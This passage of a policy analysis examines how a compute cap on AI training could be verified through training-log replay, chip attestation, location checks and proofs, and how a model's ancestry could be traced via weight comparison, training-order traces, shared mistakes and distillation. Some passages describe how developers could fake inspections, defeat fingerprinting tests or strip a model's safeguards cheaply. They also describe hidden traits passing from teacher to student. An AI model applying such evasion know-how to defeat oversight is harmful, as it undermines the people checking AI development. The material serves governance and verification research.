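To test whether a log is true, an inspector can repeat parts of the training. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a method for this in 2023, called proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over the seed, the data in order, the code and the checkpoints, and the inspector works through them:

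1. Generate the starting weights from the seed and compare them with the first checkpoint. A developer that secretly started from a trained model would fail this step.
2. Choose some of the segments between checkpoints and train again from the first checkpoint of each, using the logged data.
3. Compare the result with the next checkpoint.
4. Measure how well each checkpoint predicts the text it has supposedly just seen. A model usually does slightly better on recent training text than on similar text that it hasn't seen.

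The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the method caught all the forgeries known from earlier research. V4-Pro has about 13,000 times as many weights.

The computation an inspection needs depends on how much of the training run the inspector repeats. If V4-Pro's developer had saved checkpoints that divided the run into 1,000 equal segments, repeating 60 of them would take 6 percent of the original computation, or about 20 days on 1,000 H100s. An inspector who chose those 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that had faked 5 percent of the segments.

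H's developer could cheat differently, by logging 4 trillion tokens honestly and hiding the other 38 trillion in a single segment, where the weights would suddenly jump. Sixty random checks would find that segment only 6 percent of the time, so the inspector should also rerun the segments in which the weights changed most.

Repeating a training run often doesn't give exactly the same weights, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. An inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a forger could exploit. DeepSeek largely removed this problem by writing V4's software so that repeated calculations match to the last bit. It did this to make faults easier to find, and it reports little loss of speed. With the same software and chips, an inspector could insist on an exact match.

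The bigger obstacle may be secrecy. Inspectors need the training data, the code and many copies of the weights, which together are most of what a rival would want to steal. The developer would probably insist that inspectors work on its premises, where they would need a way to trust its machines.

### Evidence from the chips

Hardware attestation could help prove how a model was trained. A chip signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The H100 already has a secure mode that does this. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the mode slowed typical queries to models of 8 to 70 billion weights by less than 7 percent. They did not measure training, which could slow down more because thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

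An attestation shows which software a chip loaded, but it doesn't count the chip's operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that H100s already have counters for this, but they were designed for finding faults and aren't protected from tampering. The protected meters in one proposal would take up less than 1 percent of the chip's area. The paper cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had it.

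A chip's owner can also attack the hardware directly. In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment, and a haven's government could spend far more.

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer without copying its key to a nearer machine.

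This check works the same way for models of any size and uses almost no computation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips.

### Proofs that reveal no secrets

A zero-knowledge proof would solve the secrecy problem by letting a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The proof is a small file that an inspector could check in moments, but producing it takes far too long. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million weights, although checking the proof took about 130 milliseconds.

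V4-Pro processed at most 94.4 million tokens per step, so its pretraining took at least 350,000 steps. Proving them at 15 minutes each would take ten years, and each step involves vastly more arithmetic than a step for the small image model. A complete proof for a model like H is therefore impractical unless the methods improve enormously.

The other checks also cannot yet be fully trusted. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of training data, chip locations and computing workloads as unsolved problems.

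### Who has to cooperate

If the developer refuses to help, the operator of the data centre might have useful records. Cloud companies already log chip-hours to bill customers. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software was right 95 percent of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

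Host governments can demand records too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

| Evidence | What it can establish | Whose help an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights and declared figures | Whether the declaration is consistent | Nobody's, once the developer has published them |
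| Signed logs | That nobody changed the record later | The developer's |
| Repeated training | That the logged data and steps produced the model | The developer's |
| Attestation | Which software a particular chip loaded | The chip maker's and the site operator's |
| Location checks | A chip's approximate position | The chip maker's and the site operator's |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That the developer did the declared calculation | The developer's |
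| Power, import and billing records | The most computation a site could have done | The site operator's or the host government's |

A haven's government could forbid everything in the table except the first row, and the parties couldn't overrule it. But if the parties made sellers prove compliance, as American customs does with goods from Xinjiang, a commercial developer would at least have a reason to press that government for permission.

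### Training in Malaysia for companies in China

The government of the country where a model was trained may need to help, even when the developer is foreign. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, as data centres in those countries began to serve Chinese customers.

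UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips entered Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Financial Express cites a report of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Another supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. It sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List.

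This makes DePue's fingerprint harder to interpret. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that Nvidia was allowed to export Blackwell chips to Malaysia, so a Chinese company that used them there didn't necessarily break the law. The same weights could have come from smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia.

American officials have disagreed about whether renting chips was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. But BIS argues in the rule it issued on November 16, 2026, that a 2023 restriction already covered data centres whose main users were Chinese companies. A compute-cap agreement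 should mention rented chips from the start to avoid such a dispute.

The new restriction depends on who uses the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers intermediaries that train models for such companies. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore or hiring a firm there to do the training.

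The threshold of about 760 H100s applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. At 40 percent of their rated speed, that many chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, almost exactly the cap supposed for H. But the rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. The same Chinese company could rent that many H100s in Texas without needing a licence under this rule.

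### What counts as a model's place of origin

A model might come from a developer in Beijing that rents chips in Malaysia from a company in Singapore. A party that wants to refuse models from non-party countries has to decide which of these places matters. The answers can differ even if only two countries are involved:

| Training arrangement | Non-party by the developer's headquarters? | Non-party by the chips' location? | Non-party by the chips' owner? |
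|---|---|---|---|
| A haven company uses its own chips at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company from a party country rents a haven operator's chips in the haven | No | Yes | Yes |
| A haven company rents a party operator's chips in a party country | Yes | No | No |

The American rule uses headquarters because it is meant to limit what Chinese companies can do. If the same test were used to enforce a compute cap, it would miss a company headquartered in a party country that did its forbidden training abroad. A test based on the chips' location would catch that company, but inspectors would need to find out where the chips were. Ownership seems the least useful test, since an operator can sell the chips or transfer them to a subsidiary without changing the training.

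If the cap applied to every model, a model's origin would affect only how much proof the parties demanded before admitting it. They could ask for full training records whenever the developer, its ultimate parent or a substantial part of the training was in a non-party country. A company based in a haven that trained its model in a party country could satisfy the parties fairly easily, because local inspectors could visit the data centre and examine its accounts.

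The requirement would have to cover the whole training run, even if the run moved between countries. Otherwise H's developer could do 90 percent of the training in the haven, move the latest checkpoint to a party country and finish there under inspection. The inspectors would see only the last 10^25 FLOP of training and miss the 9 × 10^25 that came before. They could prevent this by requiring records that go back to the random starting weights.

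## Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: whether a fine-tuned model keeps its origin

Cursor, the American coding tool that the House committees investigated, released Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Training records going back to random starting weights would have revealed this at once. Model F has a similar history, but its developer added only 1 percent to the computation used to train its base, whereas Cursor says it added about three times as much as Kimi K2.5's training had used.

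A party that refuses model H would need a way to tell whether a product like Composer 2 descends from H. It would also have to decide whether enough further training turns a descendant into a new model.

### How Kimi K2.5 came to light

Composer 2's origin was discovered through a name left in code, without any statistical test. OnMSFT reports that an X user posting as Fynn pointed to code that appeared to identify Kimi as the underlying model. Cursor then confirmed it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Dataconomy reports that Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss". In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting service, under an authorised commercial partnership.

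An authority can't count on such slips. If Cursor had renamed the model in its code, outsiders would have had little evidence except the model's answers.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first continued the pretraining, mostly on code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to good solutions.

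Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, wrote on March 20 that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor puts the share of additional training in that model at 85 percent. Both figures come from Cursor, and "compute" could mean operations, chip-hours or money.

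If it means operations, one can estimate the totals. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. At six operations per active weight for each token, the base model took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The later training would add three times that, or 1.8 × 10^25, bringing Composer 2 to about 2.3 × 10^25 in all. Under the cap of 10^25 supposed for H, the Chinese base model would be legal but the American model derived from it would not.

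Cursor told the House committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and the two are training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the total compute.

### Comparing weights

Two models trained from different random starting weights end up with unrelated weights, even if their developers use the same design and training text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. An inspector who has both files can therefore measure the correlation between corresponding weights, which should be near zero for unrelated models and close to one for a lightly fine-tuned copy.

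Cursor's training of Composer 2 gives some idea of how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights from the original. After each step of reinforcement learning, Cursor sent its other data centres only the changes in the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes. The whole model takes up about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per weight. But the changes add up over many steps, and the earlier continued pretraining also changed the weights.

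A simple comparison of two model files is also easy to defeat. Someone can reorder the units inside one model, along with their connections, without affecting its answers, and the files will no longer line up. Better tests look for units that respond to text in the same way, wherever they are in the model. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A second version of their test still worked when someone had rearranged a model or retrained single layers from scratch, and it could identify which layers of one model came from another.

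This helps a party that wants to find F, because it can order F's developer to hand over the weights. If H's developer has published H, the authority can download H's weights without the haven's help. A company that sells access to a descendant of H from abroad can refuse to hand over its weights, and the authority then has to work from the model's answers.

### Traces of the training order

Language models retain recent training text slightly better than older text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a model's origin. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing beneath newer text.

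If a developer shuffled its training text at random and recorded the order, an inspector can test whether a suspect model descends from the developer's. The inspector takes a sample of the text and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage. A descendant should assign slightly higher probabilities to passages that came later in the order. An independent model should show no such trend, because it was not trained on the text in that order.

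The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the inspector needs a lot of text. But because the order was random, the inspector can calculate exactly how often an unrelated model would score as high by luck, which is called the p-value. A p-value of 10^-8 means once in 100 million tests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested just over 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10^-8 for all but six models. Four of those six were Pythia models of the smallest size tested, and three of the four had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that hid their origin also damaged them. The test also revealed a mistake in Pythia's documentation. One widely used model had apparently been trained on a different version of the dataset than its developers stated (p-value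 10^-60).

The test still works if the suspect model returns only text, not probabilities. It is much harder when the inspector can't choose the questions, as with a program that quietly uses a model to write its messages. One version that matched phrases needed several hundred thousand tokens of output, even from an unmodified model. Another needed only 320 tokens, but the inspector had to retrain part of the original model several times, and the experiment used toy models with 3 million weights.

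The test has a serious weakness for model H, because the inspector needs the order of H's training text and only H's developer has it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a secretive developer could disclose the order of only part of the text, such as the Wikipedia articles. Moonshot might do that to catch a company that copied Kimi without permission, but a developer in the haven would have no reason to help the parties find models like F.

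### Shared mistakes

Teachers catch copied exams by looking for the same wrong answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply this idea to models in *Stemma*. They ask the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and look for wrong answers that it gives confidently, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model rarely gives. The best 40 questions become the source's fingerprint. The inspector then asks the suspect model those questions, with the options in several orders, and counts how often it chooses the same wrong answer as the source.

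In one example, the source was a Qwen model from Alibaba. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned relative gave the same answer as the source 32 times, and an unrelated model did so 21 times. On the selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Of these, 98 were related through fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation, and 672 were unrelated. When they set the threshold so that at most 1 percent of the unrelated pairs counted as matches, the test found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8 percent). The best of four earlier methods found 19 percent. Checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

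That 1 percent is based on about six false matches, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower for other models. Even if it is right, suppose an authority screens 10,000 models, 100 of which descend from H. It would find 88 descendants but also flag 99 unrelated models, so more than half of its matches would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a match as the sole basis for enforcement. A match would be a reasonable ground for demanding the developer's records or weights.

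Stemma needs detailed access to the source because the inspector has to see the probability the source assigns to each answer. Getting this access is easy if H is open-weight, but probably impossible if H's developer sells only text through an API.

### Checking many possible ancestors

An authority may not know which forbidden model to look for. If it compares a suspect with 50 candidates and each comparison has a 1 percent chance of a false match, an innocent model has about a 40 percent chance of matching at least one. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidates together instead:

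1. Send the same 100,000 unfinished sentences to the suspect and every candidate, and measure how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's.
2. Find the closest candidate. Shuffle the measurements among the candidates 1,000 times to see how close the closest one would be by chance.
3. If the real one is significantly closer, put it on the list of ancestors and remove it from the pool.
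4. Repeat until no remaining candidate stands out.

Qiu and colleagues collected 455 models with between 135 million and 3 billion weights. When a model had two real ancestors among 50 candidates, their method's list of likely ancestors included both in 96 percent of cases. The list averaged 2.1 names, so it rarely included a model that wasn't an ancestor. On a separate set of 100 derived and 100 clean cases, the method missed fewer than 3 percent of the derived ones. Older methods that tested one pair at a time wrongly flagged more clean models as the pool grew.

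The method has trouble with close relatives of the true ancestor, which can resemble the suspect almost as much as the ancestor does. The signal also fades from one generation to the next. Qiu and colleagues found only 13 models with three known ancestors in a row, too few for a test. The method can only pick from the candidates it is given, so it can't identify H if H isn't among them.

Qiu and colleagues also propose using the result as evidence for the defence, since clean models scored above 0.85 on their scale and derived ones close to zero. A seller that had to prove its model doesn't descend from H could cite such a score. But a test that finds no resemblance is weak proof of independence if the seller had a reason to remove the resemblance beforehand.

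### Further training, merging and disguise

A model keeps many traces of its origin after ordinary fine-tuning, and sometimes even after long further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order in which two OLMo models first saw their training text, after one had trained on 544 billion more tokens and the other on 2.3 trillion. This took 64 million tokens of queries for the first model and 256 million for the second, where the result was also weaker. It is unclear how well any of these methods would work on Composer 2, which has more than 70 times as many weights as the largest model in the three studies (14 billion).

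Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. It works best when the models share a base, so the result usually still resembles that base. But a merged model can have several parents, and a test that identifies only the most similar one will miss the others. An authority would care about every parent, since H might not be the most similar one.

A model's origin is much harder to identify when its developer is trying to hide it. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to defeat their test, and they concede that a developer who knew which public questions the probes came from could change the model's behaviour on them. Keeping the questions private would help. But in 2025 Anshul Nasery and colleagues designed attacks that defeated all ten of the recent fingerprinting methods they targeted, while leaving the models useful to customers.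 Comparing weights is harder to fool than comparing answers, so an authority that can demand the weights should do so.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A 2025 dispute showed that a similarity score settles little when the accused company denies the accusation. Huawei published the weights of a model called Pangu Pro MoE at the end of June. Within days, an obscure group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely the weights varied in certain parts of each layer, then compared the two models' results across all layers. The correlation was 0.927.

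Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied training the model on top of another company's. It said it had designed the architecture itself, trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and used some open-source code under the proper licences.

The score of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares two curves with a few dozen points each, and such curves could look alike because developers use similar designs and training methods. Interpreting the score would require the scores of many pairs of models that are certainly unrelated. Kuditipudi and colleagues can calculate the chance of a coincidence by using a random shuffle, but nobody could do this for Pangu and Qwen. Qiu and colleagues cite the accusation as a reason to want methods with known error rates. Huawei could have answered it more convincingly by letting an inspector regenerate the starting weights from the seed and repeat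 the first part of the training.

In an earlier case, in 2024, a small team with links to Stanford released Llama3-V, which closely resembled a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both models could read ancient characters on bamboo strips from a collection at Tsinghua University, and both made the same mistakes. The Chinese developers had labelled images of the strips by hand and hadn't published them, so the Llama3-V team had no legitimate way to train on them. The team apologized and withdrew its model.

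### When customs treats a product as new

Even if an inspector proves that F descends from H, F's developer can argue that F is a different product, made in a party country. Customs officers have dealt with this argument for more than a century, because factories routinely make goods from imported materials.

American courts ask whether the work produced a new article with a different name, character or use. If it did, the article originates in the country where that substantial transformation happened. In *Uniroyal v. United States* (1982), Uniroyal imported the upper parts of leather shoes from Indonesia, and an American factory attached the soles. The court held that the uppers hadn't become a new article, because they were already the essence of the finished shoe and attaching the soles took far less time and money than making the uppers.

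F looks a lot like that shoe. Its developer trained it for 12 days on 1,000 chips, starting from H, which would have taken more than three years to train on the same chips. F has a new name and may be more polite or better at accounting, but H could already do most of what F can do. The comparison is less clear for Composer 2. Cursor turned a general model into a specialised programming model, and apparently spent more on training than Moonshot had. But Kimi could already write code, and Cursor's report describes it as the base for everything that followed. A court could reasonably decide either way.

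In a 2016 ruling about government purchases, Customs also accepted that compiling source code into a working program was a substantial transformation, because people read source code and computers run the program. Fine-tuning involves no such change of form, since its input and output are both weights, but a developer's lawyers would still cite the ruling.

Other trade rules avoid arguments about essence by setting a threshold for share of value. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally requires 75 percent of a passenger car's value, measured by net cost, to come from the region. American export controls cover many foreign-made products if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of their value. The limit is 10 percent for a few destinations.

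A test based on share of value works badly for a model that anyone can download free, because the result depends on how value is measured. If value means the price paid, H contributes nothing to F, and F is entirely domestic. If it means the cost of production, H accounts for 99 percent of F, since H cost $1 billion in the earlier example and F's fine-tuning cost $10 million at the same price per operation. For Composer 2, Kimi's share of the computation would be about 25 percent, which is right at the American limit.

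The American export control on weights, which the government adopted in January 2025 but never enforced, would have covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted published weights, which made sense for an export rule because foreigners could already download them. Parties trying to keep H out would have to cover published weights, because F's developer is most likely to use H if its weights are published.

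### Europe's one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines measure a modification by its computation instead of its value. To become the provider of a new model, F's developer would have to add more than a third of H's training computation, or 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It added about 3 percent of that amount. Cursor added around three times Kimi K2.5's total training computation, about nine times what it would need.

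Often the company can't know or estimate how much computation went into the original. In that case, the guidelines use a fixed figure. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the company becomes a provider when it adds more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22.

F falls between these two limits. It counts as the same model as H if the Commission has classed H as a systemic risk, and as a new model if it hasn't. So if H's developer publishes the weights, conceals the computation and escapes that classification, a model made by fine-tuning H for 12 days counts as a new European model.

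That may be a sensible outcome for the AI Act, which requires someone to write the documentation and answer the AI Office's questions. If the original developer has disclosed nothing, the company that modified its model is the next best choice. But a compute cap has a different aim, and if H's training no longer counted once a modified version became a new model, developers would have a reason not to ask how H was trained. For example, a company might add 4 × 10^24 FLOP to H, which is well within the cap if only its own training counts. The result would still be treated as H if H's total training compute were known, but as a new and legal model if that figure were lost.

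With H's total known, the rule oddly means that a developer can turn H into a new model only by breaking the cap. The developer would have to add more than 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over three times what the cap allows.

### F and Composer 2 under each rule

In the table, a model keeps its origin unless the rule would make it a new product. The answers for Composer 2 assume that Robinson's figure of a quarter is right and refers to operations.

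| Rule | Does F keep H's origin? | Does Composer 2 keep Kimi's? |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial transformation | Probably | Arguable |
| 25% of value, by price paid | No, if H was free | Probably not |
| 25% of value, by training computation | Yes (H is 99%) | On the limit (Kimi is about 25%) |
| EU one-third rule, original total known | Yes | No |
| EU fallback, original has systemic risk | Yes | No |
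| EU fallback, any other original | No | No |
| "Wholly or in part" | Yes | Yes |

The "wholly or in part" test, from the American law on goods from Xinjiang, is the only one in the table that both models clearly fail. It is simple because nobody has to measure anything once descent is proved, but it sets no limit on how remote that descent can be. A model merged from ten others, one of them a distant descendant of H, would be banned just as H is.

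Composer 2.5 shows how easily a developer can reduce the original model's share of a fine-tuned model. It contains the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, so Moonshot's contribution didn't shrink, but Kimi's share fell from about 25 percent to 15 because Cursor trained for longer. With a limit of 20 percent, Composer 2 would count as Chinese and Composer 2.5 as American.

### What Cursor's training added

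The percentage of computation spent on each stage of training doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from that stage. Cursor tested both models on its own set of programming tasks and on two public sets. The scores in brackets are those Moonshot reported for Kimi.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 |

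Cursor's extra training, which used three quarters of the computation, raised the model's score by 25 points on Cursor's own test. It raised the score on SWE-bench Multilingual by 9 points or by less than 1, depending on whose figure for Kimi one uses. The larger gain on Cursor's test isn't surprising, because Cursor trained the model for the kind of work that test measures. The extra training may have added nothing on law, history or Portuguese, or even made the model slightly worse.

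The scores also can't show what Cursor's training would have achieved without Kimi. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, and a model that starts from random numbers would have none to strengthen. Cursor's report contains some evidence that the stages of training depend on each other. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards. A strong base therefore makes every later operation more productive, which a simple count of operations doesn't capture.

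Small amounts of training can also change a model a great deal. The House committees estimated the cost of removing most of a Zhipu model's safeguards at $4,400. That would be a negligible share of the model's training cost, yet the result is much more dangerous, partly because the base model already contained the dangerous knowledge. Measured by compute share, almost all of the modified model comes from Zhipu, which is accurate for its abilities but not for its behaviour.

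An authority could estimate how much of F's ability comes from H by repeating F's fine-tuning on a legal model trained with 10^25 FLOP and comparing the two results. If F is better, the difference probably comes from its base. The comparison would take another 12 days on 1,000 H100s, and it would be imperfect because the two bases could differ in data and design as well as in computation. But it addresses the right question, which is whether F's customers benefit from a forbidden training run.

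### Whether the parties should refuse F

The parties should treat F as a descendant of H and refuse it. F's developer built on a training run of 10^26 FLOP that it could not legally have done at home, and its customers get most of what that run produced. If the parties admitted F, H's developer could also earn money in their markets by selling the weights to local companies for fine-tuning.

Aguirre's rule in *Keep the Future Human*, which adds the computation behind every earlier model to the total, gives this result without a separate test of newness. It also limits repeated fine-tuning of a legal model, which "wholly or in part" does not. A company could fine-tune a base trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and other companies could fine-tune the result, until the total reached 10^25. For a merged model, the authority would add up the training of all its parents but count a shared ancestor only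 once. A model with any trace of H would always be over the cap, which seems harsh for a distant descendant. The parties could exempt models in which H's part is too small to detect, since they couldn't enforce the rule against those.

The rule would be unfair to a developer that fine-tuned H in good faith before anyone knew how large it was. The parties could publish a list of refused models, with fingerprints that let a company check a base model before building on it. They could also give existing users a few months to switch. After that, a company in a party country could hardly claim it didn't know its base model was refused.

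The same count would apply to Composer 2. Kimi's Chinese origin wouldn't matter, because Kimi is under the cap on the estimate above. Composer 2 would be over the cap even if only Cursor's own training counted. The authority would find the best evidence for that at Cursor's own data centres and at Fireworks AI, both of which are within the jurisdiction of American courts.

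## Distillation of American models: capability without shared weights

An inspector can trace Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 by comparing their weights, but can't trace model D to H this way because D has none of H's weights. D's developer sent H questions and trained D on the answers. American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of doing the same with American models, and almost all the published evidence comes from the American companies' own customer records.

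### Learning from a teacher's answers

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. A developer that can see these figures can train the student to reproduce all of them by minimising this loss:

loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × ln p_student(v)

The sum runs over every piece of text v in the vocabulary. A student that gives the three cities 60, 30 and 10 percent has a loss of 0.60. The loss is lowest, at 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised this method in 2015. They argued that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative too. Here, the student learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

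A company that sells API access usually returns only text, so the student's developer has to treat each word the teacher writes as the right answer. The loss is then −ln p_student of that word, which is 0.51 for "Canberra" and 1.20 for "Sydney". If the teacher picks words according to its probabilities, the average loss over many replies is again 0.60. Text can therefore teach the student the same thing as the full probabilities, but it takes many more answers.

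A teacher can also help without supplying any answers for the student to imitate. It can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, or create tasks for the student to practise. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses.

### How much the student gains

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also tested distillation by fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. On a mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent and a distilled version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6 percent. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, and that version scored 47 percent. Distillation thus closed more than three quarters of the gap between that version and R1.

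The student's fine-tuning took very little computation. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 3.5 × 10^24 for Alibaba's original training of the Qwen model. Under a compute cap that counted only the student's own training, fine-tuning would add very little to the total.

Mathematics suits distillation unusually well because the student model can copy a way of reasoning and apply it to new problems. Broad knowledge is harder to transfer in a limited number of answers. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller models but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. In VOA's *US curbs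 on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects limits on distillation to affect post-training soonest, and limits on chips to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are also unlikely to keep the teacher's protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible, since a developer that collects answers about programming won't collect many examples of the teacher refusing harmful requests. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its competitors' models look dangerous.

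A teacher model can pass some traits to a student through text that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on the numbers, a student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. D starts from different weights than H, so it probably wouldn't inherit hidden traits this way.

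### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American research. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. On February 23, Anthropic also accused three companies of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with the models through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent.

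| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replacement answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming, tool use |

These numbers are a poor guide to how much each company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the text it says it trained Kimi K2.5 on. Yet researchers have improved a model's reasoning with as few as 1,000 good examples, so even the smallest of the three campaigns could have improved the company's models.

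In September, Anthropic raised its total to nearly 200 million exchanges and named Alibaba and Zhipu as well as Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model. This is some of the best public evidence that distillation mattered to a developer's plans, though it comes from one anonymous person familiar with the matter.

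### Washington's response and the replies

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. He also acknowledged in his memo that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the memo's commitments, which include sharing information with American companies and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

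A week earlier, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga had introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill would:

- give the State Department 180 days to identify who had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models;
- publish the names of those responsible;
- require officials to decide whether certain attackers belong on the Commerce Department's Entity List;
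- let the president freeze attackers' property within American reach, without requiring him to do so.

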